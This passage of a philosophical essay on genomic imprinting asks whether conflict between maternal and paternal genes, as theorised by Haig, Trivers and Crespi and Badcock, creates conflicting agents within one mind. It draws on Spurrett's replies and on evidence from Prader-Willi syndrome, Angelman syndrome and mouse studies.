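The best-known human examples are two rare disorders. Prader-Willi syndrome occurs when certain paternal genes on chromosome 15 are missing or silent, and Angelman syndrome occurs when maternal gene activity is missing from the same region. Babies with Prader-Willi syndrome suck poorly, cry weakly and sleep a lot. Children with Angelman syndrome wake often and smile and laugh a great deal, but hardly speak. Haig and others infer that the paternal genes normally make a baby more demanding. In *Transfers and transitions*, Haig (2010) concludes from such disorders that selection has favoured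 paternal genes that promote more intense suckling.

Other symptoms fit the theory less easily. From about the age of weaning, children with Prader-Willi syndrome develop an insatiable appetite. Haig suggests that this is a distorted remnant of our ancestors' conflicts over weaning. That may be right, but it lets the theory accommodate both a baby who eats too little and a child who eats too much. People with the syndrome are also unusually good at jigsaw puzzles. In *Kinship Asymmetries and the Divided Self*, Haig (2008) uses this example to show how hard it is to work out which psychological trait selection acted on.

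The result closest to everyday temptation comes from Claire Dent and colleagues (2018), who had mice choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Mice without an active paternal copy of *Grb10* made fewer impulsive choices than normal mice. Earlier work had found that mice without the maternal copy of *Nesp55* made more of them. The two genes therefore seem to have opposite effects on impatience, much as *Igf2* and *Igf2r* do on growth.

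This is good evidence that imprinted genes can have opposed effects on motivation, but not that a mouse contains a patient agent and an impatient one. In Ainslie's formula, a single number, *k*, measures a chooser's impatience. If one gene raised *k* from 0.10 to 0.14 and the other lowered it to 0.11, the mouse would discount every reward with a *k* of 0.11. The kinship theory would also have to explain how a mouse's impatience affects its relatives, since extra food for the mouse alone benefits all its genes.

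### From divided genes to divided selves

Hamilton, Trivers and Haig all reasoned from conflict in the genome to conflict in the mind, but they drew different conclusions. Hamilton drew the most general one, suggesting that different parts of the genome might contribute to contradictory strategies in one person.

Trivers went further and described the opposed parties as something like personalities. He wrote of paternal and maternal selves and of "internal voices" that urge different actions, and he thought the two selves might deceive each other. Such deception would be strong evidence of agents with different aims if anyone could show that it happened.

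But genetic conflict does not always involve the mind. Trivers describes a stretch of mouse chromosome 17 that males can pass to 90 per cent of their offspring instead of half. The genes it displaces are passed on less often, but the mouse does not have to feel or decide anything for this to happen.

Haig's account was the most careful. In the 2005 lecture, he treated rival genes as one possible source of inner conflict among others. A person might also have one response from instinct, another from culture and a third from reasoning, with no common scale for comparing them. According to Azara Blog, his example was infidelity, in which someone must weigh the chance of more children against the risk that a partner will find out.

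Okasha (2020), in *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, reads Haig as treating genetic conflict as analogous to psychological conflict. The analogy is easy to defend, since both involve parts of a whole that would do better under different outcomes, but it does not show that one causes the other.

### Two kinds of inconsistency

Spurrett's first reply concerns behaviour. Haig imagined someone objecting that natural selection should give us a consistent set of genetic biases. He answered, "Not necessarily, if we are also subject to conflict among genes." Spurrett thinks Haig uses "consistent" in two senses here, and he explains the difference using the example of a crying baby.

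Crying gets a baby more of its mother's milk and attention, so paternal genes should favour slightly more of it and maternal genes slightly less. Suppose 70 minutes a day would be best for the baby's paternal genes, 50 for its maternal genes and 60 for the genome as a whole. Gardner and Ubeda explain that at a single imprinted gene, selection tends to silence the copy that favours less activity, so the other copy sets the level. Biologists call this "the loudest voice prevails". If the gene increases crying, the baby will cry for 70 minutes rather than the compromise of 60.

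Those 70 minutes of crying are inconsistent with what would serve the whole genome. But the baby may cry for 70 minutes every day, in the same circumstances and for the same reasons, so its behaviour is consistent with itself. The genetic argument therefore supports only inconsistency with the whole genome's interests, not the self-inconsistency of someone who cannot stick to a decision.

Spurrett supports this by saying that any particular baby's crying tendency is determinate, that "it is what it is". That alone does not show that the baby is consistent, because a man who keeps his diet on Monday and breaks it on Tuesday also has a determinate tendency on each day. The baby would be inconsistent if genetic conflict made its tendency switch back and forth, but the kinship theory gives no reason to expect this. Haig needs to supply one, such as two imprinted genes that take turns being active.

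Behaviour that changes with circumstances is not enough to show that one brain contains conflicting agents. Haig (2011) expects children to respond to signs of whether their parents will stay together. If a mother has a new partner, her next baby will probably be only a half-sibling, so the older child's paternal genes benefit less when the child shares her. A child who then became more demanding would be following one rule in two situations, as people do when they carry an umbrella only on wet days.

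### Existing systems as proxies

The second reply concerns the mechanisms behind behaviour. Spurrett argued that rival genes could change the preferences in a single system without putting agents into it. Minds with two systems seem to offer more room for conflicting agents, but imprinting works by making genes more or less active, and Spurrett thinks it highly implausible that this could build a whole new functional system for one side. It might instead change the balance between systems that already exist for other reasons.

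Suppose a boy is deciding whether to share food with his half-sister. One system in his brain pulls him towards eating it with a strength of 6, and another restrains him with a strength of 7, so he shares. If an imprinted paternal gene made the first system grow larger and raised its pull to 8, he would eat the food himself. Both systems would still be doing the same jobs for the same boy, but a full explanation of why the first had a strength of 8 would have to mention the opposed interests of his genes.

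Spurrett calls such a system a proxy, meaning that one quantity stands in for another, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer stands in for the temperature. He does not mean a representative with authority to act for someone, like a person who votes on a shareholder's behalf, because that would reintroduce the agents. The strength of the boy's appetite would reflect how far his paternal genes had prevailed, but the appetite would still be for food.

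### Reason and passion

In *Genomic Imprinting*, Haig speculates, in discussing the chimeras, that some conflicts between maternal and paternal genes could appear as different parts of the brain favouring different actions. If paternal genes promote the hypothalamus and maternal genes promote the neocortex, the conflict between passion and reason might roughly match one between a father's genes and a mother's. He says he has no good explanation of why the mouse brain develops this way.

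Spurrett finds the suggestion coherent and lists what it would require. The relative size of the two regions would have to affect how much each controls behaviour. Each set of genes would also have to benefit from only one region, through the behaviour it tends to promote. If both were true, imprinting could make a person more passionate or more restrained than would be best for the genome as a whole.

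The second requirement looks doubtful, because what benefits paternal genes depends on who is affected. They should favour taking more from a mother but less from a father. Their predicted effect on behaviour towards neighbours depends on which sex more often moved away to marry. If women did, people would have shared more paternal than maternal genes with their neighbours, so paternal genes should favour generosity towards them. A larger hypothalamus is unlikely to make someone take more from his mother, take less from his father and be generous to his neighbours. For the same reason, the "paternal self" that Trivers describes would have no consistent character.

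The hypothalamus does not clearly serve selfish passions. Goos, commenting on Crespi and Badcock's theory in the same journal issue as Haig (2008), notes that the hypothalamus and nearby areas are crucial for social life. They act largely through the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, which reduce fear and aggression and help animals remember one another. The cortex, meanwhile, can plan selfish acts as well as generous ones, and a clever child might get more from his mother than one who is merely hungry.

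Even if Haig's speculation were correct, imprinting would only have shifted the balance in a contest, or a division of labour, that already existed between reason and passion. Mice and people need both a hypothalamus and a cortex, whether or not their genes have opposed interests.

### Autism and psychosis

Bernard Crespi and Christopher Badcock proposed the most ambitious theory of this type in 2008. They distinguish "mentalising", or understanding people through their thoughts and feelings, from "mechanising", or understanding things through physical causes. They argue that maternal genes favour mentalising and paternal genes favour mechanising. Maternal genes might favour mentalising because a child who attends to his mother's words and wishes is easier for her to raise alongside her other children. In their theory, too strong a paternal bias leads to autism, and too strong a maternal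 bias leads to psychotic conditions such as schizophrenia.

Some evidence fits the theory quite well. People with Prader-Willi syndrome have a high risk of psychosis if they inherited both copies of chromosome 15 from their mother. Paternal genes also promote growth before birth, so the theory implies that large babies have a higher risk of autism and small babies a higher risk of schizophrenia. Sean Byars and colleagues (2014) found roughly this pattern in Danish medical records. But birth size has many causes besides imprinted genes, including the mother's health, so the pattern supports the theory only indirectly.

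The evidence from Angelman syndrome is less clear. Crespi and Badcock argue that people with this syndrome, who lack maternal gene activity, have stronger autistic features than people with Prader-Willi syndrome. Haig points out that Veltman and colleagues (2005) concluded the opposite. He also notes that autism appears in infancy, when the mother matters most, while schizophrenia usually appears much later. The genes involved may therefore have evolved in different social settings, and the two conditions need not be opposite ends of one scale.

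Goos makes a related objection. If both maternal and paternal genes helped our ancestors to get on with others, too much influence from either could cause social difficulties. Too much paternal influence might impair language and planning, while too much maternal influence might cause anxiety and rigid habits. Doctors could reasonably diagnose autism in both cases. Autism and schizophrenia also appear to overlap genetically, since losing part of the gene *NRXN1* increases the risk of both. This would be unexpected if the conditions were simply opposites, though one shared risk does not refute the theory.

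None of this evidence concerns agents. As Spurrett says, mentalising and mechanising are complementary ways of making sense of the world, and healthy thinking needs a balance between them. A woman who notices that her friend is upset and then mends his bicycle has used both to help him. If imprinting strengthened one ability at the expense of the other, she might become worse at one of these tasks, but the abilities would not be agents working against each other. Crespi and Badcock did not ask whether people with autism or schizophrenia have more inner conflict than others, so that question would remain open even if their theory were completely right.

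### Whether a proxy could become an agent

A proxy's strength reflects a gene's interest, but the proxy does not pursue that interest. Spurrett allows an exception if the system is already an agent. If the boy's appetite could plan and find new ways to get food when someone blocked the usual one, a gene that strengthened it would be strengthening an agent. But the gene would not have made the appetite an agent. The appetite would aim to get food and, like Stanovich's automatic processes, might know nothing about the spread of genes.

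A more promising possibility is that imprinting changes what a system aims at. Dulberg and colleagues' four learners differed only in which internal level each was rewarded for correcting. If a brain contained separate learners like these, an imprinted gene could alter the reward of one of them, for example by making a mother's attention more rewarding. This would require only a change in the activity of a gene that affects the reward signal, not a new organ. The learner would then acquire its own ways of getting attention, including some that natural selection had never directly favoured. The genetic evidence does not show whether human brains contain such learners.

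In the abstract for an earlier draft, *Intragenomic conflict and Intrapersonal Conflict*, Spurrett suggested that rival genes might also influence behaviour as mind-controlling parasites do, bypassing the normal system for selecting behaviour. Some parasites make infected rodents less afraid of cats, in which the parasites reproduce. Rival genes would have a real way to express their interests by such means, but this would not require an agent in the animal's mind. The parasite benefits once the rodent loses its fear, even if nothing in the rodent wants to meet a cat.

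An imprinted gene that affects behaviour would not be enough to show that an agent in the brain serves one parent's genes. One test would use the fact that a young animal's paternal genes lose less when it takes more from its mother if her next offspring has a different father. Suppose the animal could tell when this was likely, and one system in its brain then began to demand more from her. If she ignored the animal's cries, that system would have to try another way to get her attention, such as feigning injury. A second system with the same information would have to keep working against it.

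Even this pattern could come from a single system that followed a rule about when to be demanding and used the animal's general intelligence to carry it out. Researchers could test this by silencing the paternal copy of the relevant gene in the first system alone. If the animal merely became less demanding, the gene had probably been adjusting the strength of an ordinary motive. The case for an agent would be much stronger if the system could still plan and learn as before but stopped using those abilities to take more from the mother when a half-sibling was on the way.
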